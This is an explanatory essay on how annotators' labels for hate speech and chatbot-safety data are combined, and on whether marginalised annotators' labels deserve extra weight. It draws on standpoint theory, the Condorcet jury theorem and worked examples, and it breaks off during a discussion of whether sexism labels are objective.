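# Giving more weight to marginalised annotators: when a group's bias helps a model, and when it does harm

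## How labels are combined, and what amplifying a group means

Software that filters hate speech or screens a chatbot's answers usually learns from examples that people have labelled. Developers hire annotators to read posts or answers and choose a label for each from a fixed set, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". They then train a model to match these labels and measure its accuracy against other labelled examples that they held back from training.

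People disagree about what is hateful or unsafe, so most projects ask several annotators to label each example, then combine their labels into one using an aggregation rule. The most common rule is majority vote, which keeps the label most annotators chose and drops the rest. Critics object that the people a post may harm often notice things others miss, and that majority vote discards their judgment when they are outnumbered. They propose keeping those judgments in the data or amplifying them. Amplifying a group means giving its labels more influence on the model than its share of the annotators would.

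### From five answers to one label

*Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024) uses a post that compares women to flowers, delicate and deserving of tender care, to illustrate a compliment that some readers find kind and others sexist. The post comes from a collection of tweets in which five crowd workers judged each post. Each worker chose one of six classes for the content (such as a stereotype, an endorsement of inequality, or not sexist) and one of three for the phrasing. Four of the content classes and one of the phrasing classes count as sexist, so choosing any of them amounts to answering "sexist".

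Suppose that two of five workers called the post a stereotype and the other three saw nothing wrong with it (the split is invented). Majority vote records only "not sexist", which discards the two objections and the reason for them. The post now looks the same as one that all five found harmless. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) point out in *What Majority Labels Hide* that this loss also affects testing, where a model that agrees with the dissenters is marked wrong.

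Other rules for combining labels keep more information about disagreement. A soft label records the proportion of annotators who chose each answer, so the flower post is labelled 40 per cent sexist and the model learns to reproduce that figure. A perspectivist model learns to predict each annotator's answer separately, which preserves who disagreed as well as how many. Both methods have drawbacks. When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained models on Arabic comments, soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators' answers on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones.

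Dataset makers settle disagreements between annotators in several ways, not only by majority vote. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive language, of which 48 used a simple majority. The makers of 27 brought in extra annotators from outside the original pool, eight held meetings to settle disputes, and nine discarded the disputed items. A few broke ties towards "hateful" or set their own threshold for the hateful label. The makers of 78 datasets reported nothing about who the annotators were, so nobody can now check whose answers were overruled.

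Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of detail that a dataset can publish: the winning label alone, the share of annotators who chose each label, each annotator's answers without names, and those answers together with the annotators' backgrounds. Only the last lets a reader see how a particular group voted.

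### Three meanings of "bias"

Much of the disagreement over dissenting labels depends on what "bias" means. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, note that researchers conflate a statistical sense, distance from the true value, with a social one, prejudice. If the average label counts as the truth, then anyone far from the average is statistically biased, and is easily suspected of prejudice too. It helps to define a group's bias neutrally, as a systematic difference between its labels and other people's, without assuming that the difference is an error.

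Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research to take such differences apart. The label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is

*Y*<sub>ijt</sub> = *μ*<sub>j</sub> + *β*<sub>j</sub> + *ρ*<sub>i</sub> + *σ*<sub>ijt</sub>

where *μ* is the item's true label, *β* the effect of its difficulty, *ρ* a stable tendency of the annotator, and *σ* whatever happened to go wrong on the day.

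Random error is the *σ* term. In one of their illustrations, an annotator judges twice whether Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, and answers true the first time and false the second because of tiredness or distraction. Majority voting reduces this kind of error well. If five annotators each get a yes-or-no item right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time.

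Systematic error is part of *ρ*. For example, a lack of vitamin D can raise the risk of fractures, but an annotator without medical knowledge marks this claim as false both times they label it. Extra votes from people with the same gap in knowledge make the problem worse. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) warns more generally that aggregation can amplify a bias that annotators share.

The flower post is harder to judge because there is no medical textbook to consult. The two workers who object to it may do so every time they see it, and may object to every post like it, so their answers also show up as a stable *ρ*. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines systematic error as a consistent departure from the concept one set out to measure, but here the annotators disagree about what the concept "sexist" covers. Chew and colleagues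 allow for such cases by letting the true label differ between annotators. Asking people the same question twice will expose random error, but it will not show whether a stable difference is a blind spot or an insight. The argument that an affected group's difference is often an insight comes from standpoint theory, which holds that people who reflect on an oppression and resist it together come to understand it better.

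In a recent dataset, Bazaid and Zubiaga had 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic labelled for sexism. Each dialect had three native speakers, who labelled every comment in it. The annotators gave the same answer to a repeated comment 93.4 per cent of the time, and averaged 98.3 per cent on hidden test comments whose answer followed plainly from the guidelines. They were not careless, yet they disagreed on 34.1 per cent of the comments. Among the three Moroccan annotators, who all read the same comments, one labelled 33.2 per cent sexist and another 55.3 per cent. The most likely explanation is that they had different thresholds for sexism. The checks cannot settle which threshold is right, because the test comments were all clear cases.

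Disagreement looks similar in preference data, where people pick the better of two chatbot answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two such datasets, which found that annotators disagreed on over 30 per cent of the examples and that error alone explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements.

### Ways to amplify a group

A marginalised group is one with less social power and more exposure to the harm in question, whatever its share of the annotators. A numerical minority is the annotators who are outnumbered, on one item or across a whole dataset. The two often coincide, but not always. Women can make up most of the annotators on a project about sexism, and the only annotator who disagrees with the rest about a post may be a man who sees no harm in it. A method that gives more weight to every outvoted label will also give more weight to his.

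Suppose now that the two workers who objected to the flower post are women and the other three are men. There are five main ways to give the women's view more influence:

- Recruit more women. If three more join and agree with the first two, the vote becomes five to three for "sexist".
- Weight their labels. If each woman's vote counts double, two women outvote three men by four to three.
- Let any one of them flag an item. A single "sexist" from a woman then settles the label, whatever the other four chose.
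- Train a separate model on the women's labels. The developers then have a second verdict on every new post, and have to decide when to act on it.
- Predict the women's view when the model is in use. The system estimates how women would label a new post, including one that no woman has yet seen, and takes that estimate into account.

Small groups need a great deal of recruitment, although it sounds like the simplest method. If a fifth of the pool belongs to the group and a project draws five annotators at random for each post, about a third of the posts will have no annotator from the group, and members will form the majority on only about 6 per cent. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated this situation in *NUTMEG*, with 150 annotators, split 80 to 20, and 500 items with five labels each. As they raised the share of items on which the two groups truly differed, majority vote kept recovering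 the larger group's opinion but got steadily worse at recovering the smaller group's.

Their own method estimates both a separate answer for each group and how careless each annotator is. It recovered most of the smaller group's opinions. With five labels per item, it was 92 per cent accurate for a group that made up 30 per cent of the pool. For a group that made up 10 per cent, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well. On real data, the method improved predictions of how groups rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness, probably because opinions in that dataset did not differ systematically between demographic groups.

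Weights can also reduce the group's influence. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes annotators as voters, and the usual reason for weighting voters unequally is their estimated reliability. Standard estimates count disagreement with the consensus as a sign of unreliability, so a careful member of a small group who sees things differently is outvoted and then also given less weight.

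Separate models don't have to be based on demographic groups. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped annotators by how often they agreed with one another and modelled each group. This predicted labels better than either training on the majority label or modelling every annotator individually.

### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Studies of these methods often use four scores. The table uses invented results to compare a model's labels for 100 posts with the majority's labels.

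| | Majority: hateful | Majority: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the post | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Model lets it pass | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. A model can raise its recall by flagging every post, but this lowers its precision, so researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two. Here F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, here hateful and not hateful.

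Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and it works equally well for two annotators or for an annotator and a majority label. The model and the majority agree on 85 posts in 100. Since one labels 25% of posts "hateful" and the other 20%, chance alone would produce agreement on 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65 of posts, or 65 in 100. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

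"Truly hateful" in these definitions means only "hateful according to the reference labels". Suppose the targeted group would call 30 of the same posts hateful, and the model flagged 22 of those. With the group's labels as the reference, precision rises to 0.88, recall falls to 0.73 and F1 becomes 0.80. Most of the model's apparent over-flagging disappears, although only the reference labels have changed.

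### Whose labels majority vote removes

Few studies have directly measured how well the majority vote represents annotators. Prabhakaran and colleagues used kappa to measure each annotator's agreement with the majority label on eight tasks. For the label "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3, so the vote represented a third of the pool badly. One dataset, on sentiment, also recorded the annotators' backgrounds. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant gap, while differences by gender and by politics were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26), and less is at stake in labelling sentiment than in labelling hate speech.

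*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on annotation, makes the much stronger claim that majority vote is a primary site of demographic discrimination and typically defaults to a Western, White and male perspective. It also argues that high agreement scores reward projects for removing annotators who disagree with the rest. The review draws on 346 papers, selected from 30,897 records from seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, which three researchers sorted into themes.

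Munir and colleagues do not measure the default they describe, but cite two earlier studies for it. They did count which regions the 346 papers in their review focused on. The Global North, broadly the rich Western countries, accounted for 72.8 per cent and the Global South for 10.1 per cent. These figures are good evidence about where researchers look, but only indirect evidence about whose votes lose, since they concern who might never be recruited to vote at all.

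Safety ratings offer a more direct test. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted a rule-based model to each demographic group's ratings and compared it with a model of the majority label. Most groups had rules that marked some items as unsafe when the majority called them safe. The majority label missed the least for groups that formed the majority in their demographic category. The study proposes adding the missing rules to the majority's model. However, the rules can only make an item look more unsafe, so adding them doesn't help a group that thinks the majority flags too much.

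Pandya and colleagues tested the opposite of majority vote, a minority rule that gives each post the label the fewest annotators chose. They make no claim about the identities of the annotators in this minority. On the tweets labelled by five workers each, the rule changed the label of about a third of the posts, yet the share labelled sexist in the test data rose only from 31.5 to 34.3 per cent. The rule must therefore have changed labels from sexist to not sexist nearly as often as the reverse.

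In their second dataset, three annotators labelled each post, choosing from eleven kinds of sexism. Five kinds that are harder to spot, including backhanded compliments and condescending advice, made up 26.13 per cent of labels under the minority rule, 10.88 per cent under majority vote and 12.02 per cent when an expert decided. Part of the increase comes from the rule itself, because always picking the least popular answer will select rarely used categories more often even if the dissenters answered at random.

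An expert read 100 disputed posts from each dataset and judged the dissent valid, meaning that the annotator could have had a reason that one could state and defend, in 69 per cent of cases for the tweets and 76 per cent for the second dataset. Much of the valid dissent in the second dataset arose because a post fitted several categories and annotators could choose only one. Such dissent results from a fault in the form and is little evidence of clashing perspectives.

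The effect on models was larger than the effect on labels. Pandya and colleagues trained two standard language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the tweets under each rule. With minority labels, BERT called 43.4 per cent of posts sexist instead of 31.5, and RoBERTa 48.6 instead of 28.3, both well above the 34.3 per cent in the labels. Macro-F1, on a scale of 100, fell from 82.6 to 68.7 for BERT and from 84.0 to 67.7 for RoBERTa. Since each rule supplied its own test labels, the fall most likely means that the outvoted answers are harder to learn. It does not show whether the models became worse at finding what women object to. The over-flagging is still a drawback. They suggest that whether it is acceptable depends on the setting. The operators of a livestream that allows no sexism might accept it, while those of a large social network might want to be surer before they act.

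## Why an affected group might judge better than the majority

Pandya and colleagues gave weight to every outvoted label, whoever the annotator was. Giving more weight to one group requires a further argument that something about the group's position makes its labels worth more than other people's on the posts in question. Feminist philosophers have worked on such an argument since the 1970s, a theory of knowledge called standpoint theory. A separate moral argument holds that people who bear a harm should have more say over it even if they understand it no better than anyone else, and the two arguments favour different annotators.

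### The theses of standpoint theory

Standpoint theory began as an adaptation of Marx, who thought workers were better placed than owners to understand capitalism. In 1983 Nancy Hartsock applied this idea to the division of labour between the sexes, arguing that the work that fell to women, such as childcare and housework, gave them a more accurate view of social life than men could get from their own work. In 1986 Patricia Hill Collins used the phrase "outsider within" to describe the position of Black women in the United States. A Black maid in a white household saw the family up close but never belonged to it, so she learned things about it that its members did not notice. Sandra Harding applied the idea to research methods. She argued that research on power should start from the lives of people who have little of it, because doing so brings up questions that nobody in charge would think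 to ask.

These writers differ on a good deal. Later philosophers, among them Alison Wylie, restated the common ground as a set of separate claims. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, give the usual three:

- The situated knowledge thesis says that what people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation, which shape their concepts and habits of attention as well as their evidence.
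- The achievement thesis says that people gain a standpoint only by reflecting critically on a form of oppression and resisting it, together with others.
- The epistemic advantage thesis says that people who have gained the standpoint of a marginalised group often know more than others about certain subjects, above all about that oppression. ("Epistemic" means to do with knowledge.)

Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of a Black woman in the US who has gained such a standpoint. She may recognise that the phrase "strong Black woman", which sounds like praise, can work as a harmful stereotype. She may also know the word "misogynoir", which means hatred aimed specifically at Black women and lets her see a pattern in remarks that would otherwise seem odd but unrelated.

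The achievement thesis is the part that people most often leave out. Wylie denies that membership of a marginalised group brings knowledge automatically, and she allows that an outsider who does the work alongside the group can come to share its standpoint. The philosopher Briana Toole gives an example that shows how a standpoint differs from experience alone. Elsabeth and Janie study in a tower in Manhattan. Elsabeth uses a wheelchair, so she has to wait for the lift, and often for someone to open a door on her classroom's floor that has no automatic button. When the college sends out a survey on accessibility, she lists what needs fixing, while Janie answers that things seem fine to her. Elsabeth knows more than Janie, but she could know all this without having a standpoint in the strict sense. That would involve working out with other people why the college regards such a building as acceptable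 and whom else the same assumptions shut out.

Labelling tasks call for both kinds of knowledge. Anyone who has had a particular slur shouted at them will recognise it in a post. But seeing what is wrong with the post that compares women to flowers requires some understanding of the effects of such compliments, and a woman who has never had reason to think about them may find the post sweet.

### The bias paradox

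Standpoint theorists accuse dominant groups of passing off a partial view as a neutral one, but they also deny that anybody has a neutral view. In 1993 Louise Antony pointed out that these positions are in tension, and called the problem the bias paradox. If everyone is biased, calling a man's judgment biased either isn't a criticism or is one that applies equally to women's judgment. An engineer who throws out the majority's labels on the flower post because the majority is biased can't then recommend the dissenters' labels as unbiased.

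Antony responded by dropping the assumption that bias is bad in itself. People have to learn from limited evidence, which they could not do without some prior leanings. It is more useful to investigate which leanings lead them towards the truth. A radiologist, for example, tends to see a tumour in a smudge where most people see nothing. Nobody objects, because biopsies show that the radiologist is usually right. The same reasoning supports defining a group's bias neutrally.

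Hate speech annotation rarely has a test that can show which annotator is right, as a biopsy can for a diagnosis. Sometimes a fact can be checked. An annotator who knows that neo-Nazis use the number 88 as code for "Heil Hitler" will flag a username that the others pass, and a quick search will confirm the meaning. No similar check would settle the flower post, and people dispute whether it has a correct label at all. It is circular to treat the affected group's labels as the truth and then use them to show that the group's bias leads to the truth.

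Kristina Rolin proposed a more modest solution in 2006. She argued that people can justify a claim using assumptions that everyone in the discussion shares, without needing a standpoint free of any perspective. Anyone may challenge one of those assumptions by giving a reason, and the others must then respond. This seems the right model for disputed labels, but most annotation projects are badly set up for it because their forms don't give annotators a place to explain their labels.

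### Membership and standpoint in annotation

Fazelpour and Fleisher apply the achievement thesis to hate speech. They argue that when the few annotators with the relevant standpoint are outvoted, recruiting more people from the same demographic group will fail if the recruits have had no opportunity to develop that standpoint. Worse, it will give the project false confidence about inclusion.

Suppose a project on sexism has one woman among its five annotators. She objects to the flower post and is outvoted four to one. The managers then replace two of the men with women, both of whom like the post. The vote is still four to one, but the panel that judged the post "not sexist" now has a majority of women, and anyone who complains will be told so.

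They advise partnering with leaders and experts from the communities concerned, with civil society organisations and with advocacy groups. They claim only that this makes it more likely that the annotators will have a relevant standpoint. This is plausible, since such organisations exist to do the collective work described in the achievement thesis. But people who join an advocacy group may differ from the community members they speak for in ways unrelated to insight. Comparisons of activists' labels with crowd workers' labels give some evidence of how large these differences are.

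They also recommend asking annotators to justify their labels, if possible in reply to someone who disagrees. A label deserves less weight if its justification rests on a fallacy or on no evidence. An answer that several people reach by different reasoning deserves more weight than one they all reach the same way. In one of their examples, an evaluator spots a privacy risk in a chatbot's answer because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. Her label looks like an outlier on its own, but two sentences of explanation would make it the most useful label in the set.

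Asking annotators for their reasons would help with the flower post too. One dissenter might write that the post treats women as too fragile to look after themselves, while the other might write that she pressed the wrong key. But somebody has to judge the reasons, and a project manager who lacks the relevant concepts may find the best reason unconvincing. Asking for reasons also favours people who write fluently over those who can recognise an insult but cannot explain why it is insulting.

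Fazelpour and Fleisher apply the argument beyond matters of opinion. When doctors disagree over how to label clinical data, for example, an outvoted doctor may know something the others don't. They add that a reader who rejects standpoint theory can still accept much of the argument, since differences in people's evidence would be enough to support it. Their paper is a philosophical argument that draws on research into how groups work, and it includes no trial of partnerships or written reasons on an annotation task.

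### When one annotator should outvote four

How much more accurate than the others must an annotator be before their label should decide the outcome? Suppose five annotators label posts as hateful or not, each label is either right or wrong, and each post is equally likely to be hateful or not before anyone labels it. One annotator, Dana, has the relevant standpoint and gets 90 per cent of posts right. The other four each get 60 per cent right, and all five make their mistakes independently.

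| How many of the other four are right | Probability | Majority if Dana is right | Majority if Dana is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 15.4% | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | 34.6% | right | wrong |
| 3 | 34.6% | right | right |
| 4 | 13.0% | right | right |

When Dana is right, the majority is right if at least two of the others agree with her, which happens 82.1 per cent of the time. When she is wrong, the majority is right only if at least three of the others are right, which happens 47.5 per cent of the time. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475, or 78.6 per cent. Dana alone would be right 90 per cent of the time, so using the majority vote loses more than a third of her advantage over the others.

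If her accuracy is *p*, deferring to her is more accurate than the vote when *p* > 0.821*p* + 0.475(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above about 73 per cent. Being slightly better than the others is not enough, because at 65 per cent she would be the best of the five, but the vote would be right 70 per cent of the time.

The same figure helps quantify Fazelpour and Fleisher's warning about demographics. Suppose the project can see which annotators belong to the group but not which of them have the standpoint. Members with the standpoint are 90 per cent accurate, and members without it are 60 per cent accurate, like everyone else. A randomly chosen member then reaches an average accuracy of 73 per cent only if at least 42 per cent of members have the standpoint. If fewer do, deferring to whichever member is on the panel is less accurate than an ordinary vote.

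Majority vote owes much of its good reputation to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version, in which voters decide independently and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right. Under those conditions, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, and its accuracy approaches certainty. About 40 annotators who are each right 60 per cent of the time would together be as accurate as Dana. When voters differ in accuracy, the theorem no longer guarantees this improvement, and adding people can make the result worse, as adding four colleagues to Dana does.

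A weighted vote can do better than a plain one. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, show that with independent voters and two equally likely answers, the most accurate rule gives each person a weight proportional to

*w* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

which is the logarithm of the odds that the person is right. *Ranking of weighted majority rules* credits Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush with a proof that the best rule always takes this weighted form. Using natural logarithms, Dana's weight is 2.20 and each of the others has 0.41. Together the four come to 1.62, so Dana prevails even when they all oppose her. In that extreme case she is right only 64 per cent of the time, which is still better than siding with the four.

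If Dana were right less than about 69 per cent of the time, the best weighted vote would give the same results as an ordinary majority. Between 69 and 84 per cent, the best rule is to follow her unless all four of the others disagree. At 80 per cent, this rule is right 80.5 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for always following her and 75 per cent for the majority. In this example, whom to listen to matters much more than the exact weights.

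Real collections of posts seldom contain equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones, and a lone annotator who calls a post hateful is less likely to be right when hateful posts are rarer. If Dana calls a post hateful and the other four annotators disagree, the chance that she is right falls from 64 per cent when half the posts are hateful to 31 per cent when only a fifth are. This assumes that each annotator is as accurate on hateful posts as on harmless ones.

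The weakest assumption is that annotators make mistakes independently. Annotators who never meet can still make the same mistakes because their votes have common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions shared evidence, shared concepts and shared surroundings such as noise or heat. Standpoint theory predicts such a shared cause, since people who lack a concept will tend to miss the same posts.

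Suppose a fifth of the posts are disguised insults that the other four always miss, and each of them is right 75 per cent of the time on the rest. Their individual accuracy is still 60 per cent overall. Dana is 90 per cent accurate on both kinds, but the other four outvote her on every disguised insult she catches, so the majority is always wrong on those posts. The majority is right on 93 per cent of the other posts, which is better than Dana, but the disguised insults reduce its overall accuracy to 74 per cent. Adding more annotators with the same gap could never raise it above 80 per cent. If the four always gave the same answer, they should together count as one vote, and deferring to Dana would be better whenever she was more than 60 per cent accurate.

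The example therefore supports deferring to Dana only on the kind of post where the other annotators share a blind spot, and still counting their votes on other posts. To do this, a project has to know which posts are of that kind.

It also has to know how accurate Dana is, and the usual way of estimating this counts her disagreements with the majority against her. Political philosophers face a similar problem with proposals to give better-informed citizens more power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Estlund accepts that some citizens are more competent than others but rejects rule by the competent because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. An annotation project can accept a lower standard of proof, and could at least test people on posts with a checkable meaning, such as coded numbers. Their results may not predict how well they judge a backhanded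 compliment.

### A say for those who bear the harm

Even if Dana is no more accurate than anyone else, one could still argue for giving her more influence because the posts are about people like her. If the filter lets too many through, she will be reading them long after her colleagues have forgotten the job. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Under that principle, giving everyone one vote is unfair when one person has far more to lose than the others.

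Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, separate the moral and political grounds for diversity from the epistemic ones, and show that different grounds call for differently composed groups. Take a population in which a dominant group makes up 40 per cent and three others 20 per cent each, one of them marginalised. One pool of annotators is 60 per cent dominant, with 20 per cent from each of two other groups and nobody from the marginalised group. A second pool is 60 per cent marginalised, with the same two groups at 20 per cent each and nobody from the dominant group. The pools score equally on a measure of balance between groups, but the first scores higher on a measure of how well it represents the population. The second can count as more diverse under what they call a normic concept of diversity, which takes account of who has historically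 held power. The moral basis for the normic concept is social justice, while the basis for representation is the ideal of representative democracy.

They also object to the "business case", the idea that institutions should value diversity only so far as it improves performance. This makes people from marginalised groups justify their presence by the gains they bring. The objection also applies to annotation. If Dana's vote counts extra only because she is accurate, a company may drop her as soon as a cheaper model matches her labels.

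Unlike standpoint theory, the moral argument gives people extra say because of their exposure to harm. A woman who has never thought about sexism therefore has as strong a claim as a campaigner. A male sociologist gets no extra say, even if he has gained a feminist standpoint. The panel with two new women who liked the flower post may have been no better informed than the old one, but it gave more say to the people such posts are about.

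However, a filter also harms people when it removes their harmless posts, and some of those people belong to the group it is meant to protect. Under a principle of proportional stakes, their losses count too, so the principle doesn't justify letting any one member's flag settle the matter.

A developer could also protect the group without giving it extra votes, by making the filter more cautious. If letting a hateful post through does five times as much damage as removing a harmless one, the filter should remove any post with more than a one-in-six chance of being hateful. But somebody has to choose that ratio, and the accuracy of individual labels doesn't determine it. The moral argument is most convincing here, because the choice is about how much harm one set of people should put up with for the convenience of another.

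### Essentialism and the source of the advantage

The oldest complaint against standpoint theory is that it is essentialist, treating all women, or all members of some other group, as if they shared one nature and one outlook. Susan Hekman made this charge against Hartsock in 1997, and Hartsock firmly denied it. Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, grants that Hartsock's argument left questions open, including whether all women share the experiences she described and how those experiences would lead to more accurate beliefs. People also belong to several groups at once, so it is unclear whether to look to the most oppressed members of each group for the best knowledge. An annotation project has the same problem when it reports "the women's label" for a post, because women of different classes, faiths and ages may agree with one another no more than they agree with men.

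The achievement thesis answers part of the charge because it attributes the advantage to something people do. Wu answers another part with a computer model in which the two groups differ only in who listens to them.

Each simulated person in the model repeatedly chooses between two options. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is slightly better, but nobody knows whether it is better or worse. Each person starts with a random degree of belief that B is better, tries B if that belief is above 50 per cent and A otherwise, and then updates the belief on the results. For example, if B would succeed 60 per cent of the time if better and 40 per cent if worse, someone who is 70 per cent confident that B is better becomes 78 per cent confident after seeing one success. Only trials of B provide new information, because A's success rate is already known. People also learn from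 each other's results, but members of the dominant group ignore whatever the marginalised group reports, while the marginalised group listens to everyone.

Wu ran the model 10,000 times for each combination of settings, with communities of 3 to 18 people, of whom between a sixth and two thirds were marginalised. The marginalised group found the truth more often and faster than the dominant group. In all but the easiest learning problems, it also did better than an equally large community in which everyone listened to everyone. When B has an unlucky start, a community that shares all its results tends to abandon B at once. The dominant group hears about fewer of the bad results, so some of its members go on testing B, and the marginalised group learns from their results. However, the community as a whole finds the truth less often and more slowly than it would if everyone listened.

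Having more information explains only part of the marginalised group's advantage. In a variant where people mostly had contacts in their own group, and members of both groups heard from the same number of people, the marginalised group still found the truth more often, though generally more slowly. In another variant, where the dominant group merely discounted the marginalised group's reports, both groups found the truth equally often, but the marginalised group found it sooner.

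This shows that a group can come to know better merely because others don't listen to it, without assuming that its members are different by nature. Wu claims only that this is one possible source of an advantage. The advantage also depends on the dominant group sharing its own results. If it doesn't, a small marginalised group may learn less well. Wu and Zollman, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, discuss how to tell when such a model fits a real society. The model fits annotation least well on feedback, because people in the model see whether each attempt succeeded, while annotators almost never find out whether a label was right.

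Lidal Dror argues that oppressed people tend to understand their oppression better than privileged people do, because they have more relevant experience and more reason to think about it. He denies that they have an advantage in principle, except where what an experience feels like bears on whether a claim is true. He argues that privileged people could learn most of the same things, so they are often to blame for not knowing them.

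This conclusion is enough for an annotation project, which only needs to know who tends to judge better now. But Dror's view also suggests teaching the other annotators what they are missing. If a week's training closed the gap in the example, accuracy would be little reason to give Dana extra weight. His exception covers questions about how a post feels to its target, such as whether a threat is frightening. *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions* (Walter and Mossner, 2026) goes further, arguing that oppression can bring an advantage in emotion as well as in knowledge. On either view, the people a post describes have a stronger claim to authority under guidelines about whether it would intimidate them than under guidelines about whether it contains a slur.

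Where training is unavailable, group membership may still be a useful clue to what someone knows. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* notes that social position can stand in for sources of knowledge that nobody can observe directly. The paper considers only epistemic reasons for seeking evidence from the oppressed, and leaves open whether moral reasons could justify something closer to full deference.

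### Whom to defer to

Liam Kofi Bright has defended standpoint theory on ordinary empiricist grounds, from the principle that knowledge comes from experience. If a society has two castes, one working on the factory floor and the other in the offices, and nobody ever changes places, then the people to ask about the factory floor are those who work there. This argument requires no special theory of knowledge, only the observation that oppression keeps people's experiences apart.

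The example is persuasive, but it works in both directions. The office workers know more about the offices, so it supports listening to whoever has the relevant experience, whether or not they are oppressed. For hate speech, those people are fairly often the targets of abuse, since they have usually seen more of it. But a moderator of extremist forums may know a new coded phrase long before anyone in the target group does.

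In *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* (2024), Bright proposes that on questions important to a marginalised group, people should often defer to the group's majority view. He supports this with Condorcet's theorem and links it to W. E. B. Du Bois's thought. He also rejects the achievement thesis, because he suspects that in practice educated people decide in advance which opinions count as an achieved standpoint, and then discount group members who disagree.

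The suspicion has some force against the story of the flower post. All anyone knows about the two new women on the panel is that they liked the post, so anyone who says they lack a standpoint is doing exactly what Bright describes. A defender of the achievement thesis can reply that oppressed people sometimes absorb demeaning ideas about themselves or other marginalised groups, and that a majority vote among them would pass those ideas on.

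By Condorcet's arithmetic, a majority vote of 25 group members will be right about 85 per cent of the time if each member independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only about 15 per cent of the time if a common prejudice lowers that chance to 40 per cent. Bright's view therefore suggests asking many ordinary members, while Fazelpour and Fleisher's suggests asking a few people with experience of the issue. The better choice depends on whether most members judge posts of the relevant kind better than chance, which can't be determined from only one or two members' labels per post.

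Both proposals assume that the people asked are a fair sample of those they represent. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò doubts this. Jacobin's *Oppression Is Not a Prep School* (2022) sets out his case against what he calls deference epistemology, the habit of "passing the mic" to whichever marginalised person is present. He argues that the habit caricatures marginalised people, gives too much power to the elites among them, and weakens relationships between people working together. He does not dispute the older idea that a person's position affects what they know, but he thinks deference goes against it, because the people in the room got there through a good deal of selection.

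Annotators are also a selected group. They need a computer, free hours and fluency in the language of the instructions, and the group members most exposed to abuse may be the least likely to have all of these. Doubling the weight of the members who did sign up also doubles the influence of whatever sets them apart from the rest. Before choosing a weight, a project would do well to find out how its annotators from the group differ from the people the posts are likely to reach.

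## Is hate speech a fact or a matter of opinion?

The calculations about Dana assumed that every post has a correct label. Many researchers deny this for hate speech. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) write in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that some beliefs about what is hateful are more widely accepted than others, but that "there is no single objective truth". (NLP, natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language.) If so, giving Dana extra weight cannot make the labels more accurate and needs a different justification.

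### The case against treating every label as valid

In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) accept that every annotator's view of how cheerful or gloomy a text sounds is valid. They think it is a mistake to treat judgements of racism and sexism the same way, because then the label of someone who holds a racist belief is considered as valid as the label of someone who recognises that belief as racist.

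Their argument starts from stereotypes, which they regard as the core of every "ism". A stereotype is a belief that many people share about what a group is like or ought to be like. Stereotypes are serious because they are shared. One person who thinks women are fragile matters much less than a society that thinks so. Being shared also makes stereotypes observable, so psychologists can catalogue a culture's beliefs about women without asking whether any particular reader minds them.

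Offence, by contrast, is the outrage or disgust a person feels, and it depends on what they care about. An American is more likely than a European to take offence at the burning of an American flag. Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that a statement is hate speech if it contains a stereotype, regardless of who takes offence or whether the reader would allow it in a given forum.

They then have to explain why annotators disagree so much. They argue that some annotators are really reporting how offended they feel. Others miss the stereotype, especially when it sounds flattering ("women need to be protected") or uses the language of biology (women evolved to be nurturing). Others see it but won't say so, because they agree with the statement and calling it sexist would imply that they are sexist too. On this account, the flower post is sexist because it expresses the belief that women are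 delicate, and the three workers who passed it were wrong.

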